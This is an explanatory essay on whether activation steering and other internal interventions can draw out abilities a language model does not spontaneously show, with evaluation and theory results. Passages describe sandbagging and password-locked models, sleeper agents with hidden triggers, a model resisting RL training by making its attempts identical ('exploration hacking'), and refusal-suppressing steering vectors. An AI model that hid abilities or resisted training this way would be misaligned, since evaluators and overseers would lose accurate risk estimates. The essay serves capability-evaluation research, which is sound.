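# Can internal interventions elicit behaviors a language model does not spontaneously produce?

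## What it means to elicit a behavior from a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program draws from those probabilities to build an answer. Users therefore see a sample of what the model could produce, taken under the prompts they happened to write. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model is already capable of. It can be as simple as asking a better-worded question, or it can be an internal intervention, where a researcher changes the numbers the model computes while it runs or the stored numbers (the weights) that determine those computations.

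Researchers disagree about what internal interventions can do. They may only make behavior more likely that the model would sometimes have produced anyway, or they may bring out behavior, and even ability, that no ordinary prompt would elicit.

The answer matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers use to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A model's failure on such a test is reassuring only if the model really lacks the ability. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, note that frontier laboratories now use reward-based training to bring out dangerous abilities before release, and that the resulting risk estimates may be falsely reassuring if the training fails to bring out an ability the model has. A model with a hidden ability can score the same as a model that lacks it, but the risks differ.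 Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that a hidden ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so that people with few resources could do it, whereas having to teach the ability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

### From a prompt to an answer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token in the prompt. That list is the beginning of the residual stream, a running record at each token position that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 and an early favorite for steering experiments, the list has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. A layer does not overwrite the list:

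x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + what the layer computes from x

A layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier token positions and a feed-forward network to process each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

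p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the user or developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and greedy decoding always takes the top one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

This formula never gives a token zero probability, so in the strict sense every model can produce every text, including a correct answer to any question that has one. But if an answer is 100 tokens long and each token has a one-in-ten chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody will ever sample it. For this reason, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject mathematical possibility as a standard for ability. They propose "accessible support"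 instead, meaning the behaviors a model can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling, search and training. This standard is more sensible, but it makes the answer depend on the budget, since a model that cannot do something in ten tries may do it in ten thousand.

### Ways to intervene

Spontaneous behavior is what a model does under ordinary prompts and sampling, with its internals unchanged. The table lists the interventions roughly in order of depth.

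| Intervention | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Text in, text out |
| Adding a steering vector | Activations, while the model runs | Reading and writing activations |
| Setting a coordinate | Activations, while the model runs | The same, plus examples of honest performance |
| Adding noise | Usually the weights, at random | The weights |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, toward example answers | The weights (or a developer's fine-tuning service) and examples |
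| Reinforcement learning | The weights, toward higher reward | The weights (or such a service) and a way to score answers |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) illustrates the main differences between prompting, steering and fine-tuning with a path through a landscape. Prompting changes where the path starts, steering deflects it, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape. Prompts and steering vectors stop having an effect as soon as they are removed, while fine-tuning is hard to undo.

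To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of text, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. While the model then works on some new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activation h:

v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

h becomes h + αv

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, steered a model using only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model was completing "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered one produced a declaration of love. They had to search for the right layer and strength α, which was typically between 3 and 15. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive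 Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples and added it at every token position after the user's prompt. Neither method requires training, but both require access to the model's activations, so the company that runs a commercial model can steer it this way but its customers cannot.

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. Setting a coordinate moves each activation as far as it needs to go. One scales v to length one, so that h·v measures how far the activation already lies along that direction, and replaces this value with a target t*:

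h becomes h + (t* − h·v)v

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), the target is the value the coordinate has when the model performs honestly, and the subjects are models that researchers trained to underperform. The procedure is called reference-grafting. The study scores it by the gap recovered:

R = (accuracy with graft − accuracy when locked) / (accuracy when honest − accuracy when locked)

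If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% when honest and 50% under the graft, R is 0.75. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) attributes an earlier negative conclusion about steering partly to the choice between adding and setting.

The crudest method is to add noise, in the form of small random numbers, to the model's weights and run the test again. Random numbers contain no information about any task, so the score should drop. If it rises, something was probably suppressing it.

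The remaining interventions are forms of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts x with example answers y and adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p(y|x), which makes those answers more probable. Li and Liu point out that the same formula applies whether people wrote the answers, a search procedure found them, or a stronger model generated them. The behaviors fine-tuning can add depend on where the examples come from, and rich enough examples can produce behavior the original model rarely or never showed.

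Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model generates its own, a scoring rule R rewards them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀, with a weight β. The best solution to that problem has a simple form:

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y) / β)

The trained model q is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If a good answer is a million times rarer than a bad one but earns one more point of reward, it becomes the more likely of the two once β drops below roughly 0.07, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. A benchmark score can therefore jump even though training has only amplified answers the original model could already give. The formula is idealized because it covers all possible answers, while in practice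 the model has to produce a good answer before training can reward it. Jang and colleagues note that GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, gets no learning signal from the rewards when the attempts are identical. A model could resist training by exploiting this dependence on its own attempts.

### Why a behavior may never be seen

If testers try a model on a task and do not see the behavior they are looking for, there are at least five possible explanations, and they call for different interventions.

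A model may not show a behavior in testing because the behavior is rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that gives only safe responses in a small beta test, then reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. If one request in ten million triggers the behavior, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of catching it, while a billion requests will produce it about a hundred times. Finding such a behavior takes only more samples or a good extrapolation, not an internal intervention. Jones and colleagues forecast risks across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested.

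A behavior may depend on a trigger that nobody has tried. The clearest examples are artificial. Jang and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024, which have a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. RL without the cue largely failed to remove the behavior. Password-locked models hide an ability in the same way. In these cases, more sampling helps only if the prompts happen to contain the cue.

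A model may also compute the right answer without expressing it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, adding the true one by hand if it had not come up. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every false one, although the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. "Suppressed" is a slightly strong word for this, because the experiment shows that information in the activations did not reach the output, not that anything in the network was blocking it. Recognizing a name is also easier than coming up with it. Still, anyone judging the models by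 their answers alone would have concluded that they did not know these facts.

A model may lack an ability but be able to learn it quickly. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. No programming language existed then. *Introducing talkie* reports that models trained on text this old nevertheless solved some problems from a standard programming test when the prompt included a few Python functions as examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by shifting them five places back. This is far from being able to program, since the decoder is nearly a copy of the encoder with a minus sign.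 But the model could not have written it without the examples, and its weights did not change, so prompting can teach a model a little as well as elicit what it can already do.

Finally, the model may lack the ability or knowledge altogether. The developers of a model trained on pre-1931 text measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to it. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that surprise increased for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Some later events can be guessed from earlier ones, but the winner of a particular election in 1960 cannot, and no direction in the model's activations represents that fact. A researcher could still search for a vector that makes the model print the winner's name, but the knowledge would then come from the researcher.

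### Capability, propensity and latent ability

Some of these explanations concern what a model can do, and others what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls the first a capability and the second a propensity. More of a capability does not normally hurt, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task, so the battery gives each test item a lower and an upper limit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. In that study, systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because their propensities differed. A wrong answer from a model that guesses too readily, or a refusal from one that is too cautious, is weak evidence about what the model can do.

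Safety evaluations need to measure both what a model can do and what it would do. *PropensityBench* (2025) focuses on what models would do if given dangerous tools, and finds that this is largely decoupled from what they can do. An intervention that makes a model more willing to attempt a task changes its propensity, and that change alone can raise its score. When a score rises after an intervention, researchers should usually test this explanation before concluding that the intervention created a skill.

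Elicitation is harder to distinguish from teaching, which is training that gives a model an ability it did not have. In theory, the contrast is clear enough. For Li and Liu, training elicits when it reweights behavior already within practical reach, and creates a capability when it extends that reach. But the two can look alike from outside. Donoway and colleagues observe that both can start from the same performance on a test without examples and improve with more data.

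What would count as evidence that the ability was there all along? Jang and colleagues propose two conditions, and a model that meets either has what they call a latent capability:

- Prompt sensitivity: there is a prompt with a similar meaning on which the model succeeds with a probability well above zero.
- Parameter proximity: there is a nearby setting of the weights, less than some distance δ from the present one, with which the model succeeds on the original prompts.

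They present these as possible heuristics and invite improvements, which is about the right level of confidence. The heuristics depend on what counts as "similar" and "nearby". A prompt that contains a worked solution to a closely related problem has roughly the same meaning as the original, and Talkie's Python shows how much such examples can contribute. A large δ will include models that have learned the ability from scratch, and there is no obvious cutoff.

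Neither condition mentions activations, but parameter proximity covers the simplest case of steering. Adding the same αv at every token position is equivalent to adding a constant to that layer's output, and that constant is just another parameter. Whether the change is small again depends on the size of αv. It seems reasonable, then, to call an ability latent if it does not appear under the prompts tried but does appear after a small change to the prompt, the activations or the weights. This definition covers the triggered and suppressed cases well. It also includes some abilities that were absent but quick to learn, which may not bother a tester worried about misuse, because those abilities also take little effort to obtain.

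### Does steering only reweight?

The reweighting claim is that steering only shifts probability among computations already plausible under the prompt. People make a weak and a strong version of it. The weak version is that steering adds no information about the task, so whatever the steered model gets right comes from what was already in its weights and prompt. The strong version is that steering can only produce what some prompt would also produce. If the strong version is true, testers without white-box access (access to activations or weights) lose only convenience, because a long enough search over prompts would find everything that steering finds.

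Both ideas go back to the work on activation addition, although it did not commit to either. In a later revision of their paper, Turner and colleagues write that prompting techniques can improve performance without supplying extra task-relevant information. The weak form extends this idea to steering. Turner and colleagues doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill, but they thought it might elicit capabilities that prompting cannot, contrary to the strong form. These two views are compatible, because a fact can be stored in the weights, out of reach of every prompt, and still come out when someone edits the right activation.

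The weak form is easy to believe for a vector made from "Love" and "Hate", but less obvious for one optimized against a set of correct answers, because 1,600 freely chosen numbers can hold a lot of information about those answers. Anyone testing the weak form therefore has to report where the vector came from.

Turner and colleagues checked whether their method was just an indirect way of adding a word to the prompt. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, taken from layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, made the model's completions angrier. Inserting the raw word embeddings (the lists of numbers the model looks up before any layer has run) at the same layer had a very small effect at most, so the first twenty layers contributed most of the vector's effect. This result is evidence about the mechanism, but it cannot settle the strong form, because plenty of ordinary prompts will make GPT-2 write angrily.

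More recently, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports evidence that no prompt reproduces steered activations. This does not by itself refute the strong form, because two different activations can lead to the same text, and an evaluator cares about the text. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that, in the two settings it examined, steering did not work by recreating the state the model is naturally in when it performs the target task. Copying that natural activation into a single layer achieved less than 2% of the effect of copying it into all the remaining layers. Steering can therefore work through a mechanism the model does not normally use, so it is risky to infer from a successful intervention that some prompt would have had the same effect.

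## What theory says an added vector can and cannot do

The reweighting claim is exactly true only when the steering vector is added after a transformer's last layer. At that point the model only has to turn the activation into token scores, so a short formula gives the vector's effect on every probability. The formula doesn't hold at earlier layers. The theory there consists of separate results about prompts, biases and small weight changes, most of which need some adaptation before they apply to steering.

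### At the last layer

Let W be the matrix that converts the final activation h into scores, one per token. Most models normalize (rescale) h just before this step, which we can ignore for now.

 The unsteered score of token y is (Wh)_y, and adding αv to h raises it by α(Wv)_y. At temperature 1, the steered probability p′ is therefore

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(α(Wv)_y)

Steering multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that depends on the token and the vector but not on the prompt. The resulting formula looks like the one for an ideally trained RL model, with α(Wv)_y in place of the reward term, but a reward can also depend on the prompt and the whole answer.

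An added vector can multiply a token's odds by a very large factor. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001, and the vector raises its score by 7 nats (natural-log units) relative to all the others. This multiplies the token's odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, taking them from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1.1 to 1. Its probability becomes 0.52. Without further training, the vector has made a token that would have appeared about once in a thousand samples the most likely one.

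Small changes to each token's probability also compound over a long answer. If each correct token of a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, about 9 in 10¹⁶. Adding 2.2 nats to each correct token's log-odds raises its probability to 0.9 and the whole answer's to 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. The answer would then appear about five times in 1,000 samples.

A vector added at the last layer gives a token the same boost at every step, but the correct token changes from step to step. A vector that favors "7" therefore favors it even where "7" is wrong. Such a vector can make text more numerical or more French, but it cannot in general make it correct. The calculation works only if the model itself computes which token is correct at each step and the vector acts early enough to give that computation more influence.

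*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the effect of increasing α in a simplified model where each prompt has its own freely learned activation and a concept is a set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then fall. A token gains probability only while its push is above the average push, weighted by the current probabilities, and that average rises with α. Eventually, all the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The same pattern appeared in eleven real language models. At a strength of 200, a "joy" vector made "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens, and a "math" vector did the same for "algebra" and "Pythagorean", although a model that merely repeats such words is not doing mathematics.

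They also proved that steering a perfectly trained model always increases its average prediction error, in proportion to α² when α is small. This is a weak argument against elicitation, because it applies to a model that is already at its optimum and so can only get worse. A model that underperforms on some task is not at its optimum for that task.

### When later layers read the change

If the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, the remaining layers compute from the changed activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered scores as

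scores = W · norm(h + αv + R(α))

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, norm is the final normalization, and R(α) is everything the later layers add. The vector still reaches the output directly through the residual stream. Steering would remain close to pure reweighting if R did not change with α, but it does, by an amount that differs for each prompt.

As a toy example, suppose one unit in a later layer computes max(0, x − 5), where x is a quantity the model computes from the prompt and lies between 0 and 3 on ordinary inputs. The unit's output is then always zero, so it carries no information about x. Adding 5 to the unit's input makes its output equal x, and the model's answer can depend on x where it did not before. A fixed list of token factors could not do this, because applying the same factors to an answer that is the same for every x gives a result that is also the same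 for every x. The unit is a dormant pathway, meaning a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive but an intervention can activate. The weak form of the reweighting claim still holds, because the unit and its weights already existed and the vector added only a constant. The strong form fails if no prompt can push x above 5.

Something similar happens in real networks, at least in ones trained for the purpose. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes 7-billion-parameter models that learned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The researchers changed one hidden part of the state in the activations without changing the text. The main model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When the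 researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was applying its own update rule to the state supplied by the edit.

Steering can also succeed without doing this. On one version of the task, a more standard steering vector, built from average attention outputs, produced the target state 64% of the time, even though only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state. In ordinary language tasks, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as long in another.

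When the added vector is large enough, the model's scores no longer depend on the prompt, so the model cannot show an ability to answer the question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that R(α) stays bounded, so normalization leaves almost nothing but the vector once α is large enough. Even small additions can be unreliable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studied the directions in which a slight change to the vector affects behavior most abruptly. These directions account for only 1% to 5% of a typical averaged vector's squared length, but steering along them reversed the intended behavior 53% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition. An evaluator whose vector fails may therefore have found roughly the right direction, with a small harmful component mixed in.

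It also matters whether the intervention adds something or enlarges what is there. The usual method, adding a fixed vector, is an offset. Amplification instead scales up whatever component the activation already has along a direction d of length one:

h becomes h + a(d·h)d

If d·h is zero, amplification does nothing at any strength, while an offset still adds the component. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that amplification cannot induce a feature that isn't already present. They used amplification to make five models' answers briefer, cutting the average from 108 tokens to 61. Success with amplification is therefore somewhat better evidence that the model already represented the feature than success with an offset. It is not proof, because an activation with thousands of coordinates rarely has a component of exactly zero along any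 given direction, meaningful or not.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, skip the layers and describe behavior directly. They treat the model as if it assigned a probability to a concept c, such as "I am playing a psychopath", against its opposite. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. On a log scale the contributions add:

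log odds of c = b + a·α + γ·N^(1−κ)

The constant b is the model's initial leaning, a·α is the steering term, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ measures how much the examples count. The exponent is below one, so each further example adds less than the one before. The probability of the behavior is 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)), an S-shaped function of the log odds.

The equation predicts sudden changes. Take b = −6, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Without steering, nine examples give log odds of −3 and a probability of about 5%, and it takes 36 examples to reach 50%. With a steering contribution of 3, nine examples are enough for 50%, and 25 examples give 88%. In general the crossover comes at

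N* = (−(aα + b) / γ)^(1/(1−κ))

A tester who tries a weak vector on a few examples may see almost no effect just short of this point and draw too strong a conclusion.

Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and gave it up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Across five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

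In this equation, steering and examples are interchangeable, since enough examples can produce the same log odds as any positive push. The strong form of the reweighting claim is therefore built into the account, and the close fit supports it for these personas. But the 8-billion-parameter model only had to choose between "Yes" and "No", which it could clearly already do, and the researchers deliberately picked behaviors that it could adopt almost perfectly after enough examples. The experiments do not test whether a push could bring out a skill that examples do not. Bigelow and colleagues also found models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, where steering had no clear effect. One of their explanations is that a model may not represent the concept, in which case no amount of steering would change its belief in it.

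The straight-line effect on the log odds also holds only over a limited range. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The log odds between them rose linearly for small pushes, then flattened. The model's tendency to give a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero steering and declined in both directions. Their explanation is that ordinary text produces activations in a thin region of the space, and the later layers work poorly on activations far outside it. The analysis assumes that preference for the concept and competence at the task are independent. That is reasonable for a cheerful or gloomy restaurant review, but less so for a model that hides an ability, because there the researcher wants to change competence.

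### What prompts cannot do

If a prompt works by supplying evidence, it cannot give the model a hypothesis it lacks. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, made this precise for an idealized model that has learned to predict sequences from many different tasks. Such a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor with a prior probability for each task. If the target is a single task with a prior above zero, some long enough prompt makes the model's predictions nearly optimal. There may be no such prompt if the target requires behavior unlike that of any training task, or if it is a mixture of tasks, even when the model knows each of them.

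Their coin experiments illustrate the problem with mixtures. They trained small networks on flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, then tried to get good predictions for a mixture of two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After ten heads in a row, the best prediction for another head is 80%, because neither coin lands heads more often than that. The original predictor gives 11/12, or 92%. A text prompt can only add imaginary earlier flips, which cannot restrict the predictor to two possible coins. No prompt produced optimal predictions, but fine-tuning all the weights did.

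These experiments also included soft prompts, which are lists of freely chosen vectors that replace word embeddings. They closely resemble steering vectors in that a researcher sets the numbers directly, the weights stay fixed, and the vectors need not correspond to any text. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors made the trained networks' predictions optimal, while no six-flip text prompt did. But soft prompts failed on the mixture of two coins, even with 25 vectors.

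Text prompts are also limited. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers if each set must come from a single prompt of bounded length. Intuitively, a vocabulary of T tokens allows Tᴸ prompts of length L but Tᴺ ways to assign one-token answers to N questions, so there are too few prompts when N is larger than L. They also prove that, with high probability, prompts much shorter than the task help little, while much longer ones make the model give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token.

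Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it efficiently. This weakens the strong form in practice, because even if every steering vector could be matched by some prompt, a tester without access to the activations might never find it. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, though, and arbitrary lists of answers are much harder to fit than the regular tasks that interest evaluators.

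A better-known argument concerns prefix-tuning, a method that gives each attention layer extra trained vectors to attend to. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, with weights that sum to one. A prefix takes some share A of the weight and leaves the rest for the input:

new output = (1 − A) · old output + contribution of the prefix

A prefix shrinks an attention layer's original output and adds a bias to it, but the input tokens keep the same attention weights relative to one another. If the layer attends to the wrong word in a sentence, the prefix cannot make it attend to the right one. Genewein and colleagues report that Petrov, Torr and Bibi, who gave this analysis, also found in experiments that prefixes could elicit skills from pretraining but not teach new ones.

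Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept the argument for a single layer and for shallow networks but dispute it for deep ones, where the bias added in one layer changes the activations from which the next layer computes its attention. In their experiments on large language models, prefixes changed the attention patterns significantly but still performed poorly. They attribute the poor performance to the share A instead: a long prefix leaves the input with little influence, and a short one has little effect when the input is long. Their own method moves the trained part outside the weighted average, and in tests with few training examples it beat prefix-tuning by an average of 29 percentage points.

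An ordinary steering vector is added outside that average, so it does not have to compete with the input for attention weight. It can change the attention weights in every later layer, though not in earlier ones, so the limit proved for one attention layer is a poor guide to what steering can do in a model with dozens.

### What constants can do in principle

By contrast, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a single transformer that can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, given the right soft prompt, as long as the function's output does not change too abruptly with its input. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, lists every function on that grid, and builds a transformer that contains them all. Even with one number in and one number out, each rounded to one of ten values, the list has ten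 billion entries. The prompt is an index into this list, so it selects a behavior already built into the transformer and does not add a new one.

Wang and colleagues proved two limits for single-layer transformers that were not built for the purpose. Under mild conditions on the weights, there are small datasets that such a transformer cannot reproduce with a soft prompt of any length. Memorizing n examples also requires a number of tuned values at least proportional to n, so a vector of fixed size can store only a limited number of answers.

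Biases are even closer to steering, since a bias is a constant that a network adds to a unit's input. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with one hidden layer and fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when only its biases are trained. The result holds with probability as close to one as desired, provided the hidden layer is wide enough and its units output zero below some threshold, as ReLU units do.

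In the proof, a very wide random layer almost certainly contains units that resemble those of a network that computes the desired function, and sufficiently negative biases switch off the rest. Williams and colleagues call the widths in their proof "exceedingly massive" and treat the theorem as an existence result. In practice, a much narrower layer was enough. With 32,000 hidden units, they used the same random weights for seven image-classification tasks and changed only the biases. On most of the tasks, accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size.

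Genewein and colleagues got a comparable result with an untrained transformer. A soft prompt brought its predictions close to optimal on coin-flip tasks, although they deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The same method did very little for an untrained LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. The untrained transformer had learned nothing about coin flips, so the information about the task must have come from the soft prompt's vectors. Eliciting a behavior without changing a model's weights therefore doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability.

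The usual averaged steering vector is a long way from these conditions:

| Result | Network | Values chosen | How they are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' universal transformer | Built to contain every function on a grid | A soft prompt long enough to index them | To select the target function |
| Williams and colleagues' random network | One very wide hidden layer | One bias per hidden unit | To fit the target function |
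| Genewein and colleagues' untrained transformer | One attention layer, width 128 | 768 numbers (six vectors) | 1,000 training steps on the target task |
| Averaged steering vector | An existing language model | A layer and a strength, once the texts are fixed | By averaging activations on contrasting texts |

In GPT-2-XL, an added vector has only 1,600 coordinates and reaches the 6,400 hidden units in each feed-forward layer through a fixed matrix. It therefore cannot set their biases independently, which the theorem about random networks requires. A bigger obstacle is that a difference between two averages has not been optimized to produce right answers, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if adding it gave the network a new skill. This second obstacle does not apply to a vector optimized on thousands of correct answers.

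### Vectors compared with weight updates

If a constant can in principle do so much, how does steering compare with fine-tuning? Xu and colleagues put both in one formula. A layer computes Wh + b, and an intervention changes its output by

Δ = ΔW·h + Δb

Steering changes only the bias b. Fine-tuning can also change the weights W, which makes the shift depend on the input h. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, restricts the weight change ΔW to the product of two small matrices, but the shift still depends on h.

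Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when a change to the activations can reproduce a change to the weights. Consider a plain feed-forward layer, f(h) = W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function. (Their analysis uses a gated version, which behaves the same way here.) To a first approximation, a small change to the input and a small change to the weights have these effects:

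from activations: W₂ · φ′ · (W₁Δh)

from weights: W₂ · φ′ · (ΔW₁h) + ΔW₂ · φ(W₁h)

Two of the terms match if W₁Δh equals ΔW₁h. The last term has no counterpart, so steering before the feed-forward layer misses part of what fine-tuning can do. Steering after the layer can supply the missing part. But ΔW₁h varies with h, so Δh must generally vary too. A fixed vector can therefore reproduce a weight update exactly on one input, but only approximately across a range of inputs.

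Adila and colleagues conclude that steering is most expressive at the end of each block, after the attention and feed-forward outputs have been added to the residual stream. In one Llama model, the feed-forward output accounted for only 40% to 70% of the magnitude at that point, so steering that output alone would miss changes that steering at the end of the block can make. They trained small adapters at the end of every block that shift each activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trained values as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of its accuracy, averaged over six reasoning tests.

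Even with adapters, steering is not fully equivalent to fine-tuning. Steering at the end of a block acts on the sum of the incoming activation x and the layer's contribution F(x), while fine-tuning can change F(x) and leave x alone. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of change together sometimes beat either one, provided they forced the two to work in different directions. They also warn that their derivation is valid only for small changes, which excludes many of the vectors that researchers use.

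The most relevant comparison for the reweighting claim is a simplified version with one fixed vector per layer, trained on examples of the task. *Activation Flow* (2026) notes that other researchers have trained such vectors with reinforcement learning. In tests by Adila and colleagues, the fixed vectors scored an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. They did worst on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of digits, where the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 65% with fixed vectors, 74% with adapters and 77% after full fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that each step of a nested calculation depends on the previous result, and a fixed vector cannot adjust to that result, which leaves any adjustment to the model's own layers.

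## Whether a steered behavior belongs to the model

When a steering vector makes a model do something nobody has seen it do under ordinary prompts, the vector may have brought out something the model could already do, or it may have supplied something the model never uses on its own. The output may look the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for the difference in the activations.

### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

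*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that almost surely no prompt can give a model exactly the activation that steering gives it. (A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space.) The proof starts from the fact that a prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list all prompts and the activations they produce. The space of possible activations is continuous, so prompts miss nearly every point in it.

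But a steered activation is not a random point, so the proof still has to show that it lands in a hole. It uses an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, meaning with probability one over the random weights a model starts from. The squared distance between the two prompts' activations is a function of the model's weights. If the network's units are smooth enough, this function equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. One example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first case. Training for a finite number of steps preserves the result.

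The new proof applies the same reasoning to the distance between a natural activation h′ and a steered one:

g = ‖h′ − (h + v)‖²

If v is random, the earlier result is nearly enough, because setting v to zero gives back the old distance. An averaged steering vector depends on the weights, so the researchers had to construct weights for which g is not zero. This required only mild assumptions about the contrasting texts, such as that they are not all the same length. The probability of a match is then zero for each prompt, and because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Choosing v = h′ − h could force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

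The researchers also looked for matching prompts in three small open models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gemma-3-1b. They tested one vector that suppresses refusals and another that adds an "evil" persona, each on ten prompts. The SipIt algorithm reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. Picking the nearest token at each position mostly gave back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

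SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so the researchers also tried putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. In Llama, this moved the activations further from the steered ones. An automatic prompt optimizer and soft prompts of up to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered activations. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them, but a version of Llama rounded to 4 bits gave similar results.

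### Different states, same text

The theorem concerns exact equality of internal states, which is a much stricter condition than similar output. It applies even to a random steering vector with a length of one billionth, which would leave practically every answer unchanged. At one point the paper states that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but this follows from the proof only if "behavior" means internal states. The experiments show more than a failure of exact equality, because the distances were large. The paper leaves to future work whether some untried prompt comes close.

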